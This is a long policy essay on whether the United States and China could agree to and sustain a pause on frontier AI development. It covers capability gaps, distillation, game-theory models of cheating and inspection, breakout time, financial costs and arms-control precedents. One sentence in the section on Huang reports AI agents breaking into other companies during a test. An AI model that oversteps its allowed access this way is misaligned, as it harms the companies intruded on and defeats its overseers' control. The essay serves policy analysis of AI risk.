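Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The best Chinese models are still some months behind at the end of the year. The true gap may be larger, because these comparisons cover only publicly available models and the leading American companies have stronger ones they haven't released. It may also be larger if Chinese developers train their models to do well on well-known tests.

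When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. Epoch reported in September that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a seven-month lead is about eight points. If the score rose twice as fast, the same lead would be about sixteen. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

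If AI progress is accelerating and China stays the same number of months behind, an early pause would freeze a smaller capability gap than a later one. China should therefore prefer to pause soon. The United States has a selfish reason to wait for its lead to grow, although the danger also grows while it waits.

In a pause, the leading country gives up the chance to make its advantage decisive, while the follower risks a treaty that locks it into second place. Letting China catch up first would only shift the sacrifice from China to the US. This conflict doesn't come from secrecy, so even perfect verification wouldn't resolve it.

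Each government also has to consider what happens when the pause ends. If US export controls stayed in force, American companies could finish a long pause with far more computing power than Chinese ones and pull ahead as soon as training resumed. If China used the pause to build its own advanced chip industry, it could emerge able to overtake the US. Either could happen even if everyone kept to the pause, so a government could refuse to join without suspecting anyone of cheating.

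Under the hardwired pause, the United States would lose much of its hardware advantage when the older chips were retired, because large American companies own most of the chips whose owners are known. China has fewer chips to lose, but it would have to stop developing its own training chips just as its industry was learning to make them. Each government could complain that it was giving up more than its rival, which at least suggests that the terms don't obviously favour one side.

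### How American progress speeds up Chinese progress

Chinese AI companies learn a good deal from American ones, whereas the objection usually assumes that if one country slows down, the other will keep its pace and overtake it. The most direct way they learn is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. This gives the company the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for most of the research behind it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

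Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would slow China too. The size of the effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which nobody outside the companies knows.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that the US leads China by eight points on Epoch's index and both countries advance 14 points a year. Suppose also that eight of China's 14 points come from its own research and six from copying, and that the gain from copying falls in proportion when American progress slows.

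| American policy | American progress (points a year) | Chinese progress (points a year) | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the pace, if China learned nothing from America | 7 | 14 | About 14 months |
| Halve the pace, with copying as assumed | 7 | 11 | 2 years |
| Halve the pace and stop all copying | 7 | 8 | 8 years |
| Halt completely and alone | 0 | At least 8 | A year at most |

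On these figures, the link between the countries allows ten extra months at a slower pace. That helps, but it doesn't protect the lead for long unless the United States also prevents copying. If the United States halted completely on its own, the link wouldn't preserve its lead, because Chinese companies could keep learning from the frozen American models until they caught up, and then continue with their own research.

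The third row also shows a tension in the case for domestic pacing. The argument by Lifland and colleagues relies on a country's rival depending on its models, so it no longer applies once the country has stopped the copying. The two measures still work well together, but the same slowdown in China can't be counted as a benefit of both.

A slower leader also has to worry about what the follower builds. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a case in which the follower keeps racing while the leader adopts either a monthly ceiling on risk or a delay before companies may use new models in research. Each rule makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the chance of one somewhere in the world. The result comes from one calibration of one model, and a follower that depended heavily on copying the leader would presumably gain less ground. But it is a good reason to treat domestic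 pacing as a step towards an agreement, because pacing alone could leave the world worse off. The paper points out that in a joint pause, neither country loses ground to a rival that is still advancing.

### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

Amodei agrees that China is the main constraint, and for most of the autumn his answer was to keep the United States ahead. In the second part of his essay, however, he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. His plan for China combined coordination on safety with "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the new hotline.

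International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that his later post described what he expects to happen if a global pause cannot be achieved. Democracies would use strong regulation to pace their own companies. Chip controls, crackdowns on distillation and better security at AI companies would slow China enough for democracies to do this without falling behind. China would also slow down a little on its own, because AI is an ordinary political threat to the Communist Party, as its technology industry once was. The two governments would then negotiate limited restraints, such as hotlines and bans on the most horrific military uses.

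Amodei's plan requires very little of Beijing, so it could begin without an agreement. But it relies on measures that Beijing regards as containment. If Singer is right about the source of China's hostility, every new control that makes it safer for the United States to pace its AI development will also make a joint pause harder to negotiate. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but Amodei's plan depends on keeping them.

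Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei is wrong to rely on a domestic slowdown. Amodei rarely mentions international coordination, which suggests to Lifland that he expects a domestic slowdown to make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, so he thinks a safe slowdown must last much longer than the American lead over China.

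The group's estimates for specific measures support this. It estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The essay's proposed rule would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in AI research. If that rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

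These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. They suggest that the voluntary steps so far have barely reduced the United States' seven-month lead over China. A legal waiting period could erase half of that lead or more by the later milestone, unless China also slowed. The fear of falling behind is therefore a weak objection to the measures companies have adopted, but a much stronger one to the long slowdown Lifland wants, which is why he wants a treaty.

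Under Lifland's plan, the United States would pause first and resume only if negotiations failed. If it resumed, it would also try to slow China down, so his fallback looks rather like Amodei's main plan. He partly acknowledges the risk that the United States could lose its lead while it paused. American leaders would have to judge whether China was refusing a deal or merely bargaining, while the gap between the two countries closed. A pause of a few weeks would sacrifice little of the lead but would do little to convince China, and a pause long enough to impress Chinese leaders might use up much of it.

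### Huang's case against slowing

Huang rejects the slowdown altogether. In September he advised AI companies to "run as fast as you can". He argued that no new regulation was necessary and that a company unsure whether its product was safe should wait to release it, according to Slashdot. A company can do this immediately, without a treaty or a new law, but waiting to release a product doesn't address dangers that arise before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July did so during a test.

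Huang and Amodei also disagree about selling chips to China. In May 2025 Huang called the American export controls a failure, arguing that they had driven Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Nvidia would earn more if the controls were lifted and less if frontier training stopped, so he has a financial interest in both positions. He could still be right about the controls, which would matter to a pause. If American restrictions speed up the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry, they shorten the period in which foreign suppliers can help enforce an agreement.

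Policy institutes in Washington took up the question within days of Amodei's first essay. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected its experts' assessments of the companies' commitments, the state of the technology and the risk to the human race. A week later, in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi, Kyle Chan and Thomas Wright discussed the technology race and whether fears about extinction were overshadowing more immediate threats.

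### Starting with measures that need no trust

Governments that aren't ready for a pause can still take useful steps side by side. Sheehan recommends "parallel" discussions and actions, an approach that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts. Each country would explain how it tests for a specific danger and how it responds, and the two would report to each other regularly. Neither would make its precautions depend on a concession from the other. Such talks could produce understandings without a formal treaty, as in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

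This approach avoids the fear of falling behind because it asks neither country to give up anything it wants to keep. That also means it can't produce a pause by itself, since each country would stop only if the other did. But it might make a pause easier to reach. If Chinese and American testers found the same dangerous behaviour in their own countries' models, officials in Beijing would have less reason to dismiss the warnings as an American tactic, and officials in Washington would find it harder to call them a hoax.

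## When keeping a pause is in each country's interest

Parallel talks might help bring both governments into a pause, but neither would stay in it for long if it could do better by breaking the agreement. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help identify when each country is better off complying.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

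People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out that view in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of thinking. The table applies the paper's illustrative payoffs to the United States and China, with the American payoff first in each cell. The numbers only show how each country ranks the outcomes.

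| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice. So both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both paused.

These payoffs leave out the chance that AI harms everyone, including the country that builds it. Suppose that any race, even one with a single runner, costs each country 2 points in expected harm. Subtracting 2 from every outcome in which somebody races produces an assurance game:

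| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each country now does better to pause if its rival pauses, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2, but still does better to race if its rival races, with a payoff of 0 instead of −2. Both the joint pause and the joint race are therefore stable, and which one results depends on what each government expects the other to do.

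The danger changes the game only if it also affects a country that races alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1, to allow for risks such as misaligned AI and preventive war. This change alone only makes the outcome of the dilemma worse, since the payoff of racing alone is still 4. They then lower that payoff to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. A small lead might not be enough for domination, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre where it runs. Racing alone then has the same payoff as a joint pause, and even a slight danger to the lone racer would make the joint pause better.

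*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that an AI far beyond human ability would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control of it. A government that races because it expects a decisive victory should therefore also expect great danger. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, also rejects the usual description of the race.

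*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by measuring a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety loses ground on this measure whenever its rival doesn't, so both take less care than would be best for the world. But the formula leaves out disasters that strike both countries, so its result is close to an assumption. Economists and strategists at RAND, an American research organisation, have used both approaches. Abraham, Kavner and Moon frame the race as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

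Leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, two countries might even gain more by both racing than by both holding back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn only 1. Over a whole race, the expected totals for unsafe and safe pairs are in the ratio 68 to 59. Joint safety becomes the better choice once the maximum risk of catastrophe from unsafe play exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent. Even then, a player earns more in any single round by acting unsafely.

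### How much danger would be enough

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a loss of control must be before a pause is in a state's own interest. In their model, a leading state and a trailing one each choose to race or to pause temporarily for safety. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control harms both states by C, which can be greater than 1.

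A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

where L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing improves its odds. If the rival races, the threshold is higher:

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

If the two states are equal (L = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and B = 1.5 (the value for the lowest level of technological uncertainty in the paper's examples), the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. If the winner's advantage (W) falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, so anything that makes losing the race less frightening makes a pause easier.

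The result is different when one state has a clear lead. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both race or both pause, it would pause even if its rival kept racing once C passed about 1.4. The trailing state would join it only once C passed about 3.6, because it would probably lose the race that follows a joint pause. Between those values, the leader pauses and its rival tries to overtake it. On these assumptions, with the United States ahead, China would be harder to persuade to pause.

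Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know C, but leaders act on what they believe. They argue that the perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government summits of 2023 and 2024. This is stronger evidence about researchers and the public than about the two presidents, whose governments sent mixed signals in 2026. Two of the group's seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, but the group concludes that competition still dominates.

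### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

If leaders do not fear AI enough to prefer a joint pause, inspection has to make cheating unattractive. Let R be what a country gets from a joint pause, T what it gets from cheating successfully, and P what it gets from the renewed race that follows if its rival catches it in time. Assume that T > R > P, and let p be the chance that inspectors catch cheating in time.

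A country that complies while its rival complies gets R. A country that cheats gets P with probability p and T with probability 1 − p, or pP + (1 − p)T on average. Complying is at least as good when

R ≥ pP + (1 − p)T

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The payoffs below are illustrations, with R = 6 and P = 2 throughout.

| Value of successful cheating (T) | (T − R) / (T − P) | Lowest chance of detection at which complying pays |
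|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/5 | 20% |
| 10 | 4/8 | 50% |
| 20 | 14/18 | About 78% |

Much of the disagreement about whether a pause could last is over the size of T. Someone who expects a short lead to bring world domination will demand nearly perfect inspection, while someone who expects it to bring a few good years for exporters can accept much weaker inspection. If T were 6 or less, no country would gain by cheating on a compliant rival, and the game would be an assurance game.

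Governments can also change the other two values. If the value of a joint pause, R, rose from 6 to 7 while T stayed at 10, the required chance would fall from 50 to 37.5 percent. If R stayed at 6 but a country that cheated could expect 0 instead of 2 after discovery, the required chance would fall to 40 percent.

One way to punish a cheating country more heavily is to sabotage its AI project. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a standing threat of such sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves study but warn that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden training run was under way there.

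### If the rival may already be cheating

The condition above assumes that the rival complies, but a government could never be sure of that. Let q be the probability it gives to secret cheating by its rival, and let S be what it gets if it complies while the rival cheats successfully. Suppose that the inspectors are equally good in both countries, and that if both cheat, the result is an ordinary race worth P. Complying is then worth

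(1 − q)R + q[pP + (1 − p)S]

and cheating is worth

(1 − q)[pP + (1 − p)T] + qP

In this illustration, R = 6, P = 2 and T = 10 as before, and S = −10 because a country left behind might fear subjugation. Complying is at least as good as cheating when p ≥ (1 + 2q) / (2 + q). If a government has no suspicion that its rival is cheating, inspectors need a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, as before. They need 57 percent if the government sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating, 67 percent if it sees a 25 percent chance, and 80 percent if it sees a 50 percent chance.

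Good inspection therefore deters a government from cheating and gives it less reason to suspect its rival. But a false alarm, such as a satellite image that wrongly suggests a hidden data centre, could raise q enough to make an honest government start its own secret programme, which would then confirm the rival's suspicions.

### Breakout time

Detecting cheating only helps if there is still time to respond. Breakout time is how long a party that starts cheating needs to make a decisive or dangerous advance. A pause is safer when breakout time is longer than the total time needed to detect the cheating and respond.

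Suppose a country hides 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed on average. In a year, they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations

A run of 10^27 operations would take them about eight years. A hundred thousand such chips would need less than ten months.

By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Epoch has found that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. If that trend held, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used between 2 and 2.5 × 10^27 operations. To reach 2 × 10^27, the smaller hidden cluster would need about 16 years and the larger one about 19 months.

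A cheater could save much of this time by starting from an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. If further training with 10^26 operations were enough for a dangerous advance, 10,000 hidden chips would finish it in under ten months.

The chips don't all have to be in one place, either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a state with enough chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000 and train one model across many such sites. Twenty sites would hold 100,000 chips, though slow connections between sites would waste some of the chips' capacity.

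p depends on breakout time. Suppose inspectors take 12 months on average to find a hidden project, with the same chance of success each month, and governments need two more months to respond. If the project uses 100,000 chips for a run of 10^27 operations, inspectors have about seven and a half months to find it. p is then 1 − e^(−7.5/12), or about 46 percent, slightly below the 50 percent needed when T is 10. With 10,000 chips, the run would take long enough that the same inspectors would almost certainly find the project in time.

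### The clock in Gan's model

In those examples, the cheat's computing power stays fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, works out how long an agreement could last if computing power kept growing.

Gan takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments and presents them as a scenario, not as estimates. In this scenario, the leading country has just built AI that automates machine learning engineering. At full speed, it would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its rival is six months behind. Installed compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress, so research capacity doubles every year.

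The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. After the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. The catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G is the gap when the leader stops, δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the steady amount that the follower's own research adds each month.

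Under the pause, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. Gan assigns illustrative values to survival and strategic control, and sets the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both race. After development costs, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and a race 1. Complying is then in each country's interest if inspectors catch cheating in time with a probability of at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time, so a government that couldn't survive one successful breakout by its rival would want a much higher rate.

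Inspection also costs money, which limits when the agreement can work. If inspectors make an average of m discoveries a month and a discovery is useful only within a window of w months, their chance of making one in time is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach the 32 percent needed to deter cheating, m must be at least 0.383/w. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27 times m, and each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months long.

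| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

While both countries comply, the capability gap between them stays the same. But a follower that begins to cheat after two years has four times the research capacity it had at the start, so it needs less than half as long to catch up. At month 18.9, that time becomes too short for the pause to remain in both countries' interest. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than accept the inspections required.

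That date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last through month 31.8, nearly all of the example's 36-month pause, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The limit falls to month 10.9 if either a country needs two months to restart after discovering cheating or compute doubles every three months instead of six.

More evenly matched rivals have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The two countries could not then make an agreement at the baseline cost, although they could start one at half that cost. The growth of China's chip industry would therefore make a pause harder to keep, even if China did not intend to cheat.

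Gan also finds that fear of a shared catastrophe, although it makes cheating less valuable, can protect a cheat from retaliation. The 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race is much lower than the 80 percent that the underlying scenario implies. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible. Cooperation is then worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

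The model's weakest assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. In Gan's own simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore helps this follower only if it can use a temporary lead, for example in a war. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Even when cooperation is in both countries' interest, a joint race remains a possible outcome.

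### What the model implies for a five-year pause

On Gan's baseline figures, cooperation would stop being in each country's interest less than a third of the way through Plan A's five-year pause. In a variant with slower AI progress and a six-year pause, the limit is nearly the same, at month 19.1. Extending the baseline equations to month 48 gives a catch-up time of only about two months. Deterrence would then require roughly six times as much monitoring as at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for. A government that needed two months to respond would have no time left to detect the cheating.

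The model doesn't match Plan A exactly. Plan A would pause at the level where Gan's scenario ends, where AI makes research ten times as productive as at the beginning. This would probably shorten the time available. Plan A's inspectors would also count chips, which could slow the growth of any hidden stock.

In the simulation, a joint pause that holds for 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and one that holds for 24 months cuts it to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to reach the final level ends the danger from both. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 percent with a 24-month pause.

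Governments could keep the pause in their interest for longer by agreeing to match each other's safety research. This makes the joint pause safer and so more valuable, and in the example it extends the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Governments could also plan for inspections to become stricter each year, or schedule an earlier restart.

The most direct remedy is to stop the compute available to a cheat from growing. In the model, the catch-up time shrinks only because the follower's research capacity grows. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments tracked every new chip into a monitored facility, they would have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. The hardwired pause would go further, because new chips could not train models at all. An agreement that only limits training runs would become easier to break every year, which is a good reason to prefer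 the working group's design.

### Better methods and lost money

Better algorithms have much the same effect as more chips. At the slow end of the range Barnett cites, training methods become three times as efficient every year. If the country with 10,000 hidden chips adopted each improvement as it appeared, its run would take about two years instead of eight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and training spread over many sites will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier. They therefore think deterrence could slow AI progress but not stop it permanently.

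Discoveries also give a government that has complied so far more reason to cheat. If its researchers found a way to train a much stronger model on existing chips, it would gain more by cheating successfully than it would have when the pause began. Restricting research would reduce both problems. Governments could also lower the compute limit as methods improved, but each reduction would block additional harmless work.

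A pause could cause very large financial losses. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), written by an investor to gauge how strong opposition to a pause would be, models a two-year international pause beginning in 2028. It assumes a 90 percent cut in spending on training. In the central case, the S&P 500 index of large American companies immediately falls 27.8 percent, a loss of about $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6 percent a year later. The large cloud companies lose 34.1 percent of their value, chip companies 56.2 percent and frontier AI companies 68.9 percent.

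The investor calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary. The estimated fall in the index ranges from 18.9 to 35.9 percent, depending on how much the economy relies on AI and how much AI's value depends on new training. A LessWrong reader objected that the analysis seems to confuse the stock market with the economy, since money that leaves AI goes to the next most promising industry. This shift would reduce the damage to the country as a whole, but the owners of half-empty data centres would still lose money and lobby for a restart.

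The length of the pause makes little difference to share prices. The index falls 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one, because investors react as soon as they learn of it. But companies lose more income each year the pause continues. In the central case, AI revenue is about $600 billion below its no-pause level in the first year and $1.2 trillion below it in the second.

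These losses give governments more reason to leave the pause openly than to cheat. A secret programme can't sell products or raise share prices, so a president under pressure from investors would want a public restart. The investor expects moderate political pressure for a weaker pause, but also expects voters who fear for their jobs to push to keep it strong.

Companies could recover some of the money by using the idle chips to serve customers, as Lifland and colleagues propose. They would recover more if cheaper computing attracted more demand, as the investor's model assumes. This would work less well under a hardwired pause, because governments would gradually retire those chips. Governments could compensate the owners, or announce the timetable early enough for companies to cancel orders and build fewer data centres.

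Elections add a further temptation to end the pause. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single player, but they acknowledge that the four-year American election cycle rewards politicians for short-term gains. A president who ended the pause could take credit for the recovery in share prices well before anyone knew whether the next models were safe.

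## What past arms control between rivals shows

Rival governments have faced similar temptations over real weapons. The points on record from Eichengreen and colleagues include no earlier treaty, but other people who want to restrain AI often cite treaties. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a treaty, cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The speaker uses them only to rebut the charge that regulating AI is a crazy idea, and warns against treating the proposed treaty as normal.

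Eichengreen and colleagues' conclusion needs stronger support than that, because the United States and China would each have to hold back for years a technology that it thinks could decide a conflict with the other.

### The battleship holiday

In 1922 most admirals thought battleships would decide the next naval war. The United States, Britain and Japan had begun building programmes none could comfortably afford. At a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed large cuts and a ten-year moratorium on new battleships, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*. The resulting treaty adopted the moratorium with a few exceptions and set the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. A second treaty in 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936. Navies kept using the ships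 they had, so the halt is the closest precedent for a pause on frontier training.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote British, French and American officials who thought a country could not hide a battleship under construction. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty considered such an excess too minor to matter.

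Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at bases such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made Japan safer in its own waters. A country can therefore agree to stay behind if it gets something else it values. China might likewise want something in return, perhaps an end to some chip controls.

Competition soon moved to cruisers, because the 1922 treaty limited their size but not their number. In Japan, naval officers who wanted parity with the United States gained influence, and in December 1934 the government gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. Japan then built the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship in history, behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated the size of its guns for years. Better inspection would not have saved the treaty, though, because Japan had left it openly.

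### Missiles, from SALT I to the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964 but failed to agree. They reached an agreement, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each country count the other's missile silos without its permission. SALT I consisted of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both countries kept to the freeze after it expired in 1977, while they negotiated a successor. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted to build defences the treaty banned.

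The freeze covered launchers because they were visible to satellites. It did not cover warheads, so both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each and added thousands to their arsenals while largely complying with the freeze. A pause that covered chips but not training methods would have the same fault.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could not always track, so the two governments needed inspectors. In the table, the figures for destruction and declared sites come from the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), and the inspection totals come from the American envoy's speech in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001).

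| | United States | Soviet Union and successor states |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers destroyed | 289 | 825 |
| All items destroyed, including support equipment | 2,332 | 5,439 |
| Declared sites, including those in allied countries | 31 | 133 |
| Inspections carried out, 1988 to 2001 | 540 | 311 |

The fact sheet lists 851 inspections by the United States alone, which is probably a mistake, because 851 is the sum of the envoy's two totals.

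The two countries destroyed all 2,692 missiles within three years, mostly by blowing them up or cutting them in half in front of the other side's inspectors. Each country also stationed up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check vehicles as they left, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

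The right to inspect ended in May 2001, but the ban continued. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and tests below 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, American officials thought Russia had done both with the same missile and ended up with a mobile weapon of forbidden range. An AI developer could do something similar by combining permitted small experiments with permitted safety training.

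President Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019, more than five years after its first public accusation. In Gan's model of an AI pause, governments have only months to detect and answer cheating, so a response that slow would come too late.

Other agreements have fared no better recently. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaties on observation flights and on conventional forces in Europe among those abandoned. It adds that in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

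### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required all other members to do without them. In return, the five promised to work towards disarmament, and members gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from civilian plants into weapons. For the first two decades its inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and they missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty, until after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency has since gained wider rights of access in the countries that accept them.

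The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is still in force, with about 190 members. North Korea is the only country to have joined, left and built a bomb. But the treaty is a weak precedent for Washington and Beijing agreeing to pause their own AI development, because the United States and the Soviet Union used it to restrain other countries while expanding their own arsenals. It is a better guide to how Washington and Beijing might restrain other countries once they had agreed with each other.

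*AI breakout time* presents the 2015 agreement with Iran, which put extra limits on one NPT member, as a model for an AI pause. It argues that the agreement collapsed for reasons largely unrelated to its design, and that the United States has had far worse relations with Iran than with China. The design worked in one sense, since the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left in May 2018 after a change of president.

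### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders expanded their programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In about 1974 they created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that worked on turning plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the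 institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force, and most members have probably kept to it. But the Soviet Union, one of its two most powerful members, cheated for nearly two decades in a program that employed tens of thousands of people. This weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers to find a secret AI project, since it took about 15 years for a senior scientist from the Soviet agency Biopreparat to reach the West. The program also started under cover of legitimate medical research, and a secret AI project would probably use a similar cover.

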